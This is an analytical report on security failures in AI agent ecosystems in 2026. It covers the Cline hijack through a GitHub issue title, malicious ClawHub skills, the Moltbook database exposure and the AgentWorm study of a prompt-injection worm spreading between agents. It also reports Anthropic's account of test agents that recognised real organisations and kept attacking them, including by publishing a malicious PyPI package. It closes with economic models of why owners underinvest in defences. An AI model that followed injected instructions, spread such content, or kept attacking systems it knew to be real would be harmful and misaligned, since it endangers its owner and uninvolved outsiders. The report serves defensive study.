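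Setting up a protection can also take work. Docker, a widely used container program, routes traffic to a container's open ports in a way that can bypass the firewall rules an owner normally writes. OpenClaw therefore gives users ten additional firewall rules, and they need a matching set if Docker also uses IPv6, the newer internet addressing system. If an owner enters the wrong name for a network connection, the blocking rule may fail without warning. Some owners probably give up, but these sources don't measure how many.

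Zhou and colleagues suspect that developers of OAuth servers built only what a login needs to work and left out checks that matter only under attack. The flaws fit this explanation, since honest users can still log in when the service accepts any return address. But developers who had never heard of the check would leave the same flaws, so the scan can't show whether they skipped it to save effort or didn't know about it.

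Other protections disable features the owner wants. A guide from Kunpeng, Huawei's line of server processors, shows OpenClaw users how to restrict the gateway to the local machine. It warns that blocking public access disables features for Feishu, WeChat, WeCom and WhatsApp, because these platforms typically push messages to the server. Someone who installed OpenClaw to talk to it through WeChat is unlikely to accept that. More than a third of the exposed instances in SecurityScorecard's count were in China, where WeChat and Feishu are common, which suggests but does not prove that some owners leave the gateway public to keep these features.

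Copied example code can pass a weakness to people who never chose it. E2B's quick-start code looks for a gateway token in the user's settings and, if it finds none, uses "my-gateway-token". Anyone who runs the example without setting a token therefore has a publicly known password. OpenClaw now will not start with placeholder passwords from published examples, which suggests that its developers expect people to copy them. They have also disabled the old switch that turned off device authentication, so a guide that still sets it no longer weakens that check.

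Censys found that 42.6% of MCP services offered the same set of tool names as at least one other service, which gives some indication of how common reuse is. But the figure includes operators who run many copies of their own server, such as one with 319 regional deployments. Censys also didn't test whether reused servers were less likely to have a login. Cruz worries that AI coding assistants add to the problem, because a beginner may see an app working and not realise that the assistant has opened its server to the internet. He gives no data on how often this happens.

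The owner of an open server also sees no sign of a problem, because the agent connects and the tools work without an error, as in Cruz's demonstration. A developer who forgets the login may find out only after a stranger has used the server, whereas a missing tool is noticed as soon as someone needs it. OpenClaw refuses to start without authentication, so an owner who leaves it out gets an error and has to deal with it.

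Researchers could measure whether that changes what people do by comparing gateways installed before and after version 2.0 and testing how many accept a caller without a token. They would need to separate new installations from upgrades, because the August check runs during set-up and older gateways may never have gone through it.

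## How one compromised agent harms others, and how many must be protected

A missing login or sandbox first puts the agent's owner at risk. Other people can be harmed if the agent sends them messages, if they install something its attacker has published, if they keep credentials on the same platform, or if the agent attacks machines outside the network. A defence that blocks one of these routes often leaves the others open. The most detailed evidence on messages comes from experiments, while the other routes have documented cases from 2026.

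### Skills and packages that other people install

A single upload to ClawHub can harm every owner who installs it. Koi (2026), a company that sells protection against malicious add-ons, audited all 2,857 skills on the marketplace around the start of February and classed 341 as malicious. By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share fell from 12% to under 8%. Papers such as *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) repeat these counts but don't confirm them independently.

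A few publishers made most of the uploads. Koi attributed 335 of the first 341 to what looked like a single campaign. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a second security team, which by 5 February had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, including 677 to one account. Koi's total eleven days later was lower, so the two teams evidently counted differently.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 of them told the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite. A sandbox around the agent's tools does not protect an owner who downloads and runs the fake prerequisite himself. These figures do not measure how many people were deceived, and the skills' download counts are unreliable because the attackers inflated them.

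Anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill, so the campaign didn't need a compromised agent. In another case that February, an exposed agent did endanger other people's machines. Cline, a coding tool, used an AI agent to sort the problem reports on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file one, and the agent could run shell commands. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), written on Cline's behalf, explains how instructions in a report's title could hijack the agent and expose the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline, through storage the agent shared with the release process.

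On 17 February somebody used one of those credentials to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. That version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of 4,000 downloads, though the number of machines may differ. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a researcher at the security firm Endor Labs who rated the impact as low, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its gateway. Whoever held the credential could have added malicious software instead.

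The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January, but Cline removed the agent only after he made it public on 9 February. When Cline replaced its credentials, it deleted the wrong one and left the exposed one active. The Endor Labs researcher advised users to watch for packages that suddenly lack a signed record of where they came from, but few people are likely to check that before an update.

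### Credentials held by a shared platform

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and comment, held a login token for every registered agent. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that on 31 January 2026 the company's researchers found they could read and change the site's entire database without logging in. The database service is designed for websites to publish one of its keys, with a separate setting, row-level security, limiting what someone with that key can see. Moltbook had not set up row-level security.

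The database contained 1.5 million agent tokens, about 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages, figures that Fortune (2026) also reported. Only about 17,000 owners had registered those agents, so the number of people affected was much smaller than the number of tokens. Each token gave control of an agent's Moltbook account but not of the owner's computer. However, some private messages contained keys to other services, including OpenAI's, so the damage could have spread beyond Moltbook.

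Security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly independently found the same exposure. The Decoder's *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) and Moltbook let attackers walk through the front door* reports his warning that an attacker could post as any agent on the site, including AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's.

The ability to change posts was more dangerous to other agents than the leak. An attacker could have put a prompt injection into a popular post and waited for thousands of agents to read it. Moltbook's first two repairs protected the tokens and private messages but left posts open to changes. Wiz showed this by editing a live post, and Moltbook closed the gap about three hours after Wiz first made contact. The people who accessed the database were Wiz's researchers, and Wiz does not report that an attacker had used it before them.

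If Marta's agent had been on Moltbook, a sandbox on her laptop and a password on her gateway would not have protected its account, because only Moltbook could have switched on the missing protection.

### Attacks on outsiders

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes AI agents that broke into three organizations with no connection to the tests. No attacker had hijacked these agents. Anthropic had set them exercises to break into a fictional company's system and find a hidden piece of information. They were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

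Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had reached real organisations. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. The model obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it recognised that the system was real and continued the attack.

In the fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The model collected the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems, although it had not targeted the company. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets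 and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The first two organizations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. If that is typical, agents harm outsiders more often than is publicly known.

The low rate of six runs in 141,006 can't be applied to ordinary agents, because the models were told to attack something and ran without the safeguards the company uses for its public models. This is also the company's own account, published while it was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent evaluation group. The techniques were mostly basic, such as trying weak passwords and using services that required no login. Better defences at the victims might have stopped some of the attacks, but an isolated test environment would have protected every possible victim.

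### A worm that spreads by message

A worm is a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built one that spreads between OpenClaw agents through ordinary chat and tested it on a closed network. They reported the weaknesses to OpenClaw before submitting the paper and withheld the parts that would most help an attacker.

Xu and Chen describe how an injected instruction can move from the text an agent reads to the agent's tools, then to its stored files, then to other systems. AgentWorm goes through all of these stages. A trial of the worm counted as a success only if the new agent stored the worm's instructions, ran a test command after a restart, and passed the instructions on in its next ordinary conversation.

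The worm succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials on an unmodified OpenClaw release from March 2026 with default settings. Five models each faced nine versions of the attack, 50 times per version. Four of the models were among those OpenClaw users ran most at the time. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

| Model | Success at the first attempt | Success within three attempts | Passed the worm on |
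|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 89% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 55% |

Repeated attempts helped the worm spread. An infected agent could try to infect each new agent up to three times, with up to eight turns of conversation per attempt. Kimi's infection rate nearly doubled between the first attempt and the last. A model that usually refuses a suspicious request may still give in if the sender keeps asking.

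The worm succeeded 82% of the time when it arrived as a skill, 55% as a direct message, and 51% as a link to a web page. GLM-5 resisted direct messages and links fairly well but accepted skills in 90% of trials. Agents seem to treat set-up instructions in a skill as already approved by their owner.

Zhang and colleagues also followed 90 chains of infection through up to five further agents. Chains that relied on skills averaged 4.8 steps, and those that relied on direct messages averaged 3.0. With direct messages, each agent rewords the instructions for the next, and they gradually become vaguer and less commanding. The paper doesn't name the model used in these chains, but by its general rule it was MiniMax-M2.5. That model was the easiest to infect, so the chains would probably have been shorter with other models.

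A worm written for OpenClaw would not necessarily spread to other agent software. Hermes Agent, a framework from Nous Research, has a scanner that blocked the original test commands every time. After the researchers rewrote the attack, it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials. Both frameworks have the same underlying weakness, but this worm couldn't have spread from one to the other unless its author rewrote it.

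### Agents that pass the worm on without running its command

The last column of the table is always higher than the one before it because some agents refused the harmful command but still passed the worm on. Zhang and colleagues call them asymptomatic carriers. The gap is 15 percentage points for Kimi, which often stored the worm's instructions, then recognised the command as dangerous after the restart and didn't run it. It still followed the instruction to share the worm, which looked like an ordinary rule about conversations.

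A common defence turns many more agents into carriers, which pass the worm on without running its harmful command. OpenClaw lets owners restrict shell commands to an approved list or switch the shell off. With either restriction, the harmful command never ran in the four models tested, but 70% of agents still passed the worm on, compared with 76% with no restriction. The worm could still store its instructions because neither restriction covers OpenClaw's separate tool for writing files.

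The paper records the overall success rate under this defence as zero, because a trial counts as a success only if the command runs. That figure measures only the protected owner's risk from these particular commands. If Marta restricted her agent's shell, she would see no damage and might reasonably think the defence had worked, while her agent kept infecting her clients' agents. A test that checks for harm only on the protected machine will miss those infections.

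### Written instructions and the sandbox

Many owners try to protect an agent by adding safety rules to the text files it reads at start-up. Zhang and colleagues tested three sets of rules, taken from advice published by OpenClaw users, and compared them with OpenClaw's own controls. Each row below except the first is based on 180 trials.

| Defence | All three steps succeeded | Passed the worm on |
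|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 76% |
| General advice to be careful | 55% | Not reported |
| Rule to treat outside content as data, not instructions | 53% | Not reported |
| Rules that also forbid changes to the agent's own settings | 37% | Not reported |
| Restricted shell | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% |

The most specific rules clearly helped, but more than a third of the attacks still succeeded. The difference between the two weaker sets of rules is too small to mean much. The researchers found that when the strongest rules failed, the model had often read the safety rule and the worm's instructions in the same file, given them equal weight, and followed whichever was more specific.

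The sandbox stopped the worm in every trial. Zhang and colleagues call this complete mitigation and attribute it to how the sandbox works rather than to luck. The agent's changes go into a temporary container that disappears at the end of the session, so the worm can't store anything in the agent's real settings, whether or not the model recognises the attack.

This result applies to a worm that needs to store itself. A sandboxed agent that keeps its messaging tools can still forward a poisoned message in the same session, and the trials didn't include a worm designed to do only that. The sandbox would also fail if an attacker found a way out of the container, or if the owner gave the agent permission to change its real settings from inside.

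### How many owners had the sandbox on

On 27 April 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected every OpenClaw configuration file they could find through GitHub's public index. They found 104 files in 88 repositories and kept 82 after removing duplicates and unreadable files. Of these, 36 were backups of settings that people had run, 14 belonged to active deployments, and the rest were mostly templates.

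None of the 82 files had the sandbox on, which OpenClaw leaves off by default, and none of the 50 backups and active deployments restricted shell commands. Some owners had taken other precautions. Of the 36 backups, 29 required a login at the gateway, but only two of the 14 active deployments did. A login doesn't stop this worm, though, because the worm arrives in a conversation the agent is already allowed to have.

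The sample was not random and included only 14 deployments, while the paper puts the number of active OpenClaw instances at more than 40,000. People who publish their settings on GitHub may be more careless or more skilled than other owners. Even if the sample were random, finding no sandboxes in it would be compatible with a true share as high as 23%. The survey also counted a sandbox only if the file contained a particular entry, so it would have missed owners who ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine. The survey is good evidence that sandboxing was uncommon in early 2026, but not that nobody used it.

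The researchers also downloaded 393 ready-made personality files, which owners copy to give an agent its character and rules. More than half contained no security rules. The paper says in one place that fewer than five had rules protecting the agent's settings, and in another that none did.

### How much coverage stops the worm

Zhang and colleagues use an epidemic model to estimate how far the worm could spread. In each cycle of the model, an infected agent contacts k other agents and infects each with probability A, the success rate from the trials. Owners then clean up a share g of all infected agents, but a cleaned agent can catch the worm again.

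In the model, with 40,000 agents, five contacts per cycle and 5% of infections cleaned up per cycle, the share of infected agents settles at 95% to 97%, depending on which language model the agents use. If owners clean up half of all infections each cycle, 37% to 58% of agents remain infected.

The paper doesn't calculate how many agents would need protection to stop this, but the number can be derived from its model. At the start of an outbreak, almost every contact is with an uninfected agent, so one infected agent infects kA others, making 1 + kA in total. After the clean-up, (1 + kA)(1 − g) remain infected. The outbreak grows if this number is greater than 1, or equivalently if kA is greater than g/(1 − g).

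Now suppose that a share c of agents, chosen at random, has a perfect defence. Contacts with those agents are wasted, so each infected agent infects only kA(1 − c) others. The outbreak stops growing when

kA(1 − c) = g/(1 − g).

For Kimi, with five contacts and half of all infections cleaned up, kA is 2 and g/(1 − g) is 1. One infected agent would infect two more, and the clean-up would leave an average of 1.5 of the three infected. If half the agents had the defence, it would infect only one more, and the clean-up would leave an average of one of the two infected, so the required coverage is 50%. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

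| Success rate A | Coverage needed if owners clean up 5% per cycle | Coverage needed if owners clean up 50% per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (Kimi-K2.5) | 97.4% | 50% |
| 0.63 (average of the five models) | 98.3% | 68% |
| 0.84 (MiniMax-M2.5) | 98.7% | 76% |

Clean-up speed matters much more than the choice of model. If owners clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, an infection lasts about 20 cycles on average, and in that time the agent makes about 100 contacts. Nearly all of those contacts have to be with protected agents to keep it from infecting another. With no defence, owners would have to clean up 76% of infected agents every cycle to stop a worm with the average success rate.

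Zhang and colleagues call kA the reproduction number, but kA covers only a single cycle. The standard formula for herd immunity, 1 − 1/R, uses the number of agents infected over the whole life of an infection, so the name could mislead a reader who knows the formula. For MiniMax, kA is 4.2 and the formula gives 76%, which is correct only if owners clean up half of all infections per cycle.

The required coverage rises further when we count carriers, the agents that spread the worm without running its command. The paper uses the overall success rate for A, which leaves them out. The rate at which agents passed the worm on is a better measure. For Kimi, using it raises A from 0.40 to 0.55, and the required coverage from 50% to 64% with fast clean-up, or from 97.4% to 98.1% with slow clean-up.

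Few defences are perfect. If a defence blocks a share e of the infections that would otherwise succeed, it reduces the worm's spread by ce instead of c, so ce has to reach the value in the table. With slow clean-up and Kimi's success rate, a defence that blocks 99% of infections would need 98.4% coverage. One that blocks 95% couldn't stop the outbreak even if every agent had it.

The strongest written rules cut the success rate from 65% to 37%, so e is about 0.43, or 43%, which is below the lowest value in the table, 50%. By this calculation, an outbreak would still grow in a network where every owner had added those rules and half of all infections were cleaned up each cycle.

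Coverage below the threshold still protects the agents that have the defence, but in this model it does little to protect the others from eventual infection. If the worm had average success and clean-up was slow, it would eventually infect about 96% of agents in a network with no defences. If half the agents had a perfect defence, about 95% of the unprotected ones would still end up infected. At 90% coverage, the figure would be about 81%. Partial coverage would also slow the worm's spread, which might give owners time to react.

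### Contacts, hubs and other assumptions

These percentages depend on an assumed number of contacts per cycle. Zhang and colleagues chose five without measuring how often OpenClaw agents talk to one another, and they don't say how long a cycle lasts. With the average success rate and slow clean-up, one contact per cycle would lower the required coverage to 92%, and twenty would raise it to 99.6%. If a typical agent contacted another only once in twenty cycles, the worm would die out without any defence.

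That last case may be realistic for many agents in 2026. Reid and colleagues found that agents inside firms still interact mostly by accident, and an agent that talks only to its owner has no other agent to infect. The model fits group chats and agent forums better, because a single message there can reach many agents.

The success rates are probably also higher than they would be outside the laboratory. All the agents ran on one physical machine and exchanged messages through a simulated channel. On WhatsApp, the worm's message would compete with ordinary conversation, a person might notice it, and the platform might shorten or block it. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues expect the worm to spread more slowly and succeed less often in real networks. The rates also assume that an infected agent can try up to three times to infect each contact. If it could try only once, the first column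 of the trial results would apply.

Clean-up is the least certain part of the model. In 90 tests, no agent removed the worm by itself during five restarts, so somebody has to find it. It is unknown how quickly owners would do this, and Yang and colleagues note that researchers have studied recovery much less than spread. The model also assumes that a cleaned agent is as vulnerable as before. However, an owner who has just removed a worm might well switch on the sandbox, and then every clean-up would also increase coverage.

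The model treats all agents as equally well connected, but in real networks some agents are hubs, with far more contacts than the rest. A hub is more likely to catch the worm because more agents contact it, and it then passes the worm to more agents. Yang and colleagues identify the pattern of connections as one factor in how far an attack can reach.

An invented network shows how much uneven contact between agents can change the result. Suppose 90% of agents have two contacts per cycle and 10% have 32, which keeps the average at five. A busy agent is sixteen times as likely as an ordinary one to be at the other end of any given contact. With Kimi's success rate and fast clean-up, random protection would have to cover 88% of agents instead of 50% to stop the outbreak, but protecting only the busiest 10% would also stop it. With slow clean-up, random protection would have to cover 99.4%, while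 protecting the busiest agents first would reduce the share to about 84%.

The share of agents that have a defence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which agents they are. Protecting half the network, including the hubs, could stop a worm that would still spread if 80% were protected but the hubs were not. Individual owners usually can't tell which agents are hubs, though the operator of a chat platform or marketplace might be able to.

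Clusters, by contrast, make the worm spread more slowly than the model predicts. If Marta's clients mostly talk to one another, an infected agent soon runs out of new contacts.

The calculation applies only to harm that spreads from agent to agent. Moltbook exposed the tokens of all its agents through a single database, and Cline's users received an altered program because the company had set up one agent badly. Sandboxes on 98% of the other agents, or even on all of them, would not have prevented either incident.

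## Why voluntary adoption falls short

In the epidemic model of AgentWorm, when clean-up was slow, the worm died out only if nearly every agent had a defence. Owners who decide individually may never reach that coverage, partly through carelessness, but also because an owner who knows the risks can still be better off without a defence, depending on its cost and what other owners do. Economists worked out much of this reasoning for airlines and computer networks two decades ago, and several papers applied similar models to AI in 2026.

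### Two operators and one loss

Kunreuther and Heal (2003) begin *Interdependent Security* with airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags it checks in itself, but when they wrote, almost no airline screened bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 travelled from Malta through Frankfurt to join the flight in London, so screening every bag that Pan Am itself checked in would not have stopped it.

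An agent that accepts messages from trusted contacts is in a similar position. Suppose Marta and one of her clients each consider a protection that stops strangers from taking over their agents, but doesn't stop harmful messages from each other's agents, which both have approved as contacts. The protection costs c. Without it, an operator has a chance p of suffering a loss L from a direct attack, and a chance q of passing the same loss to the other operator. An agent can harm others without harming its own operator, as AgentWorm's carriers did, so q can be larger than p. An operator can suffer the loss only once, even if a second attack succeeds.

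If the client is protected, Marta faces only direct attacks. She expects to lose pL without protection and pays c with it, so she buys it if

c < pL.

If the client is unprotected, Marta expects to lose qL through the client even after paying c. Without protection she expects to lose pL from direct attacks, plus qL in the share 1 − p of cases where no direct attack has already caused the loss. She buys protection if c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL, which simplifies to

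c < pL(1 − q).

The factor 1 − q lowers the value of protection because, with probability q, the client's agent causes the loss even if Marta has paid for protection.

If L = 100, p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, the thresholds are 10 and 20. The table shows what Marta expects to pay in total, including for protection.

| | Marta unprotected | Marta protected, c = 15 | Marta protected, c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
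| Client protected | 20 | 15 | 25 |
| Client unprotected | 60 | 65 | 75 |

At c = 15, Marta wants protection if her client has it, but not otherwise. The same is true of the client, so the outcome is stable if both protect themselves or if neither does. At c = 25, each is better off unprotected whatever the other does. Both therefore go unprotected and expect to lose 60 each, when protecting both would have cost them 25 each.

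If neither Marta nor her client has protection and she buys it, her own expected loss falls by 10 and her client's falls by 40, from 60 to 20. She pays the whole cost but gets only a fifth of the benefit. In this example, protection for both is worth buying at any cost below 60, but neither operator will buy it voluntarily if it costs more than 20.

### When a temporary push is enough

At c = 15, the operators can get stuck without protection although both would prefer to have it, because the first to adopt it pays 15 to avoid an expected loss of 10. If a platform required both to have protection for a few months and then dropped the requirement, each would keep paying 15, because with the other protected it would avoid a loss of 20. A believable promise from one operator to adopt protection could have the same effect.

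At c = 25, the effect of a temporary requirement would not last, because each operator saves at least 5 by dropping protection as soon as the requirement ends. Keeping both protected takes a lasting requirement or a lasting change in the costs, such as a permanent subsidy or a default setting that brings c below 20.

The model covers one period and doesn't separate set-up costs from running costs. If set-up accounts for 18 of the 25, an operator who has already done it pays only 7 to continue and has no reason to stop. Existing members could then keep the defence after a temporary requirement ends. But in an open network, new owners keep arriving, and each faces the full 25.

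The incentive to protect can be much weaker in a larger group. In the airline model, a dangerous bag reaches only one other airline, so each airline's risk rises little as more airlines join. But an agent can send the same message to all its contacts. Suppose Marta's six clients are all unprotected, and each independently has a 0.5 chance of passing a loss to her. She avoids a loss from all six less than 2% of the time, so a protection that stops only strangers is worth about 0.3 to her, compared with 20 if all six were protected. Kunreuther and Heal note that in computer networks the incentive to protect approaches zero as the number of unprotected members grows.

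A requirement to adopt protection doesn't always have to cover everyone. Suppose protection costs 8 in this group of seven. It is worth at least 10 to an operator when at most one of the other six is unprotected, but only 5 when two are. A platform could therefore require five operators to protect themselves, keep them protected until the other two joined, and then drop the requirement. Requiring only four would not be enough, because each of the remaining three would still see two others unprotected and would not find protection worth buying.

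Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, extended the analysis to members who differ from one another. According to a National Academies appendix based on their later work, if one member or a small group starts to protect itself, all the others will sometimes follow. In an agent network, the best agent to start with would probably be a hub.

### Defences that the model doesn't fit

The two stable outcomes depend on the assumption that a loss happens only once. This is reasonable for an aircraft, and perhaps for a confidential document that can't be made secret again. But one attack may steal Marta's files while another spends her money. If the losses add together, protection saves her pL whatever her client does, so the lower threshold disappears. Unprotected agents still harm others, but a temporary push achieves nothing, because each operator either wants protection anyway or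 never wants it.

The model also assumes that protecting an agent doesn't help against a neighbour's compromised agent. A gateway password fits this assumption, because it stops strangers but not a trusted client's hijacked agent. The sandbox fits it badly, because in the AgentWorm trials it kept the worm from storing itself even when the message came from a contact the agent already listened to. Such a defence works more like a vaccine, so owners have most reason to want it when others lack it.

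With the same numbers and c = 25, an owner whose neighbour is unprotected would pay 25 for this kind of defence to avoid a loss of 60. Once she has it, the neighbour faces only the direct loss of 20 and won't pay 25. One owner therefore protects and the other free-rides, at a combined cost of 45. Protecting both would cost 50, so a rule requiring it would be wasteful here. At c = 70, neither would buy the defence, although their combined expected cost would fall from 120 to 90 if one of them did.

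By this reasoning, some owners in an unprotected network should be adopting sandboxes voluntarily. The GitHub survey of OpenClaw settings found none who had. The sample was poor, but the result suggests that owners see little risk, find the sandbox too much trouble, or have never considered it.

### Total effort, the weakest member and the strongest

The economist Hal Varian (2004) distinguished three cases, in which a group's security depends on the total effort of its members, the effort of the weakest member, or the effort of the strongest.

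ClawHub's safety depends mostly on the total time everyone spends checking it for malicious skills, and each additional hour makes it a little safer for all users. Suppose an hour of checking costs 50 euros, each hour is worth less than the one before, and every hour is worth three times as much to the importing firm as to Marta. The firm stops when another hour is worth 50 euros to it. That hour would be worth only about 17 euros to Marta, so she does no checking. It would be worth about 67 euros to the two of them together, which is more than it costs, so the group does too little checking.

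Protection against a worm also depends partly on the agents' total effort, but a hub's sandbox contributes more than an ordinary agent's.

The safety of a shared secret depends on the weakest member. If Marta and her clients all hold the same confidential document, an attacker needs only one agent that will give it up. Once a member is as careful as the least careful of the others, further effort on its part doesn't make the document any safer. The group can therefore settle at a low level of care that no member has reason to exceed alone. A minimum standard for every member fits this case well, because a high average gives little protection if one member is careless. The same problem arises with credentials for publishing software when several systems can reach them, as in the case of Cline, where the weak point was a badly protected triage agent.

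One good researcher may be enough to find a flaw in an SDK, so success can depend on the strongest member of the network. Wiz and Jamieson O'Reilly independently found the same flaw in Moltbook, and the second discovery added little to the first. Requiring every owner to search for such flaws would mostly duplicate work. But everyone may wait for somebody else to search, so it makes sense to give the job to the marketplace, the protocol's maintainers or a paid researcher.

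A defence can depend on one person at first and then on every owner. One person can find and repair a flaw in OpenClaw, but each owner has to install the repair. Most of the exposed instances in SecurityScorecard's scan were still running versions for which fixes were available.

### How much to spend when outsiders share the loss

Operators also choose how much security to buy. In Choi (2026), *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, a firm chooses how widely to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on security, d. Its chance of a breach is α/(α + d), and it loses λαθ if breached. θ is the AI's capability, and λ is the severity of a breach, which depends on factors such as how well the firm separates its data. Outsiders lose e times as much.

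Hold deployment fixed and let S = α + d. The firm's expected loss plus its security spending is

λθα²/S + S − α.

When deployment and security spending total S, one more unit of spending reduces the firm's expected loss by λθα²/S² and costs 1. The firm spends until the two are equal, so it chooses S = α√(λθ). A planner who also counts outsiders' losses, which are e times the firm's, multiplies λ by 1 + e and chooses S = α√((1 + e)λθ). The socially best total is therefore √(1 + e) times the firm's choice. If outsiders lose three times as much as the firm, the total should be twice what the firm chooses.

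Choi's section on welfare also replaces λ with (1 + e)λ, so the factor follows from the paper's formulas. The factor takes this value only when λθ is greater than 1. Otherwise, the firm spends nothing on security and the factor is smaller.

Because deployment is fixed, security spending has to rise by a larger percentage than the sum of deployment and security spending. In Choi's illustration for financial services (λ = 1.25, θ = 2 and e = 1), the firm deploys 1.84 units of AI and spends 1.07 on security. With the same deployment, the planner would spend 2.27 on security, more than twice as much, although the sum would rise by only 41%.

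The factor no longer holds if the planner can also change deployment. In the same illustration, the planner would cut deployment to 0.53 and spend 0.65 on security, which is less than the firm spends in total but more than twice as much per unit of deployment. A regulator who could limit deployment but not set security spending would cut deployment further, to 0.26. In this model, the firm spends too little on security for the amount of AI it deploys, and the remedy may be to deploy less.

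Choi prefers rules that limit the damage from a breach, such as restrictions on what an agent can reach, to rules that require more security spending. These restrictions reduce λ, but they also make deployment more attractive to the firm. In the financial example, halving λ raises deployment from 1.84 to 2.76 by the formulas, and the outsiders' expected loss rises from 2.91 to 3.09. The firm gains much more than the outsiders lose, before subtracting the cost of the restrictions. Still, a rule meant to protect Marta's clients could leave them slightly worse off if it encouraged her to give her agent more work.

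Choi assumes that firms give more capable AI wider access before they have the controls to contain it. Choi cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave agents more privileges than necessary but acknowledges that the survey doesn't show that access grows with capability. The severity values are based on average breach costs by industry and are presented as illustrations. Because the firm acts alone in the model, the model can't show how one owner's choice affects another's.

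### Underinvestment across a network

The preliminary paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models a network of institutions that can infect one another. Nagaraj and Lee are Federal Reserve researchers, but the paper gives only their own views. In their model, each institution chooses how much to spend on prevention, which means removing an agent's ability to take actions that could be disastrous, such as making payments. They prove that institutions deciding separately spend too little on it.

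The proof adds up the paths along which a compromise can spread. A path with one link has weight t, a path with two links has weight t², and so on. An institution deciding how much to invest in prevention counts only the paths that lead back to itself, plus 1 for its own direct risk. The socially best amount is based on the paths to everyone. The difference between the two is the institution's underinvestment.

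How far people's choices fall short of what is best for the group depends on their position in the network. Suppose Marta's agent exchanges messages with the agents of six clients, which don't talk to one another, and t = 0.2. If Marta counts only the paths back to herself, she chooses 1.32 units of prevention, but the best amount for the group is 2.89, or 2.2 times as much. Each client chooses 1.05 units when 1.58 would be best, or 1.5 times as much. A single minimum for everyone would therefore be too low for Marta or too high for her clients.

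A required minimum set according to each institution's position in the network would produce the best outcome in this model. In a simulation with 200 institutions, it reduced expected harm by 39.1%. This figure excludes the cost of the added prevention and uses illustrative parameters. The regulator would also need to know how the network is connected, and nobody has that information for an open network.

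Nagaraj and Lee contrast their result with the usual reading of Kunreuther and Heal, which describes a coordination problem that a push can solve. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a firm's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do, so there is no better stable outcome to push firms towards. The contrast is smaller than they suggest, because coordination can solve Kunreuther and Heal's problem only when the cost lies between the two thresholds. At c = 25, each operator's best choice is the same whatever the other does, so a lasting requirement is needed there too.

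### When attackers choose their targets

All these models take the attacks as given, so one operator's protection doesn't cause more attacks on others. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, drops that assumption and reaches the opposite conclusion about private defence.

In Bono's model, the attacker picks the potential victim with the highest value multiplied by the chance of success, which need not be the weakest. A well-defended bank can be a better target than an unprotected laptop with nothing on it. When one potential victim improves its defences, the attacker may move to the next. The defender gains by avoiding the attack, but society gains much less because somebody else is attacked instead. Defenders can therefore spend too much, each trying not to be the most attractive target.

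Voluntary adoption can leave everyone involved worse off, as an invented example shows. An attacker will make one attempt, against either Marta or her client, and success costs the victim 100. Protection costs 25 and reduces the attacker's chance of success from 100% to 80%. If neither protects, each has an even chance of being the victim and expects to lose 50. If only Marta protects, she pays 25 and the attacker targets the client, who loses 100. If both protect, each pays 25 and expects to lose 40 to the attack, a total of 65. Each does better by buying protection, whatever the other does, so both buy it and expect to lose 65 instead of 50.

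The result depends on how well the protection works. If it cut the attacker's chance of success to 20%, both operators would each pay 25 and expect to lose 10, a total of 35 each, and the spending would be worthwhile. With these numbers, protection is excessive only if attacks on a protected operator still succeed more than half the time. Protection would be even more valuable if good defences everywhere led the attacker to give up.

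Bono finds the opposite problem with shared detection, where organisations pool signs of attack. The formal model has one defender with N entry points and a limited capacity to analyse alerts. When that capacity has to be divided evenly, the attacker's relative advantage at the outset is proportional to

N/(1 + γ(N − 1)),

where γ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a warning at one entry point helps at the others. With ten entry points, this expression equals 10 if warnings don't help elsewhere, about 5.3 if γ is 0.1, and 1 if every warning helps fully everywhere. Even modest sharing makes a large difference.

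The same reasoning suggests that organisations would benefit from sharing warnings. But each bears the burden of reporting while others get most of the benefit, so they share too little. If a client's agent receives a poisoned invoice, for instance, a prompt report would help Marta more than it helps the client.

Bono proves the result about entry points but argues for the two claims about many defenders without deriving them. Bono credits the logic of redirected attacks to earlier work by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues. Bono also notes that shared detection can't stop a compromised supplier from passing the compromise to its customers, and can only help them notice what the attacker does next. Cline's users were such customers when the altered version installed itself with an ordinary update.

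### Which defences owners undersupply

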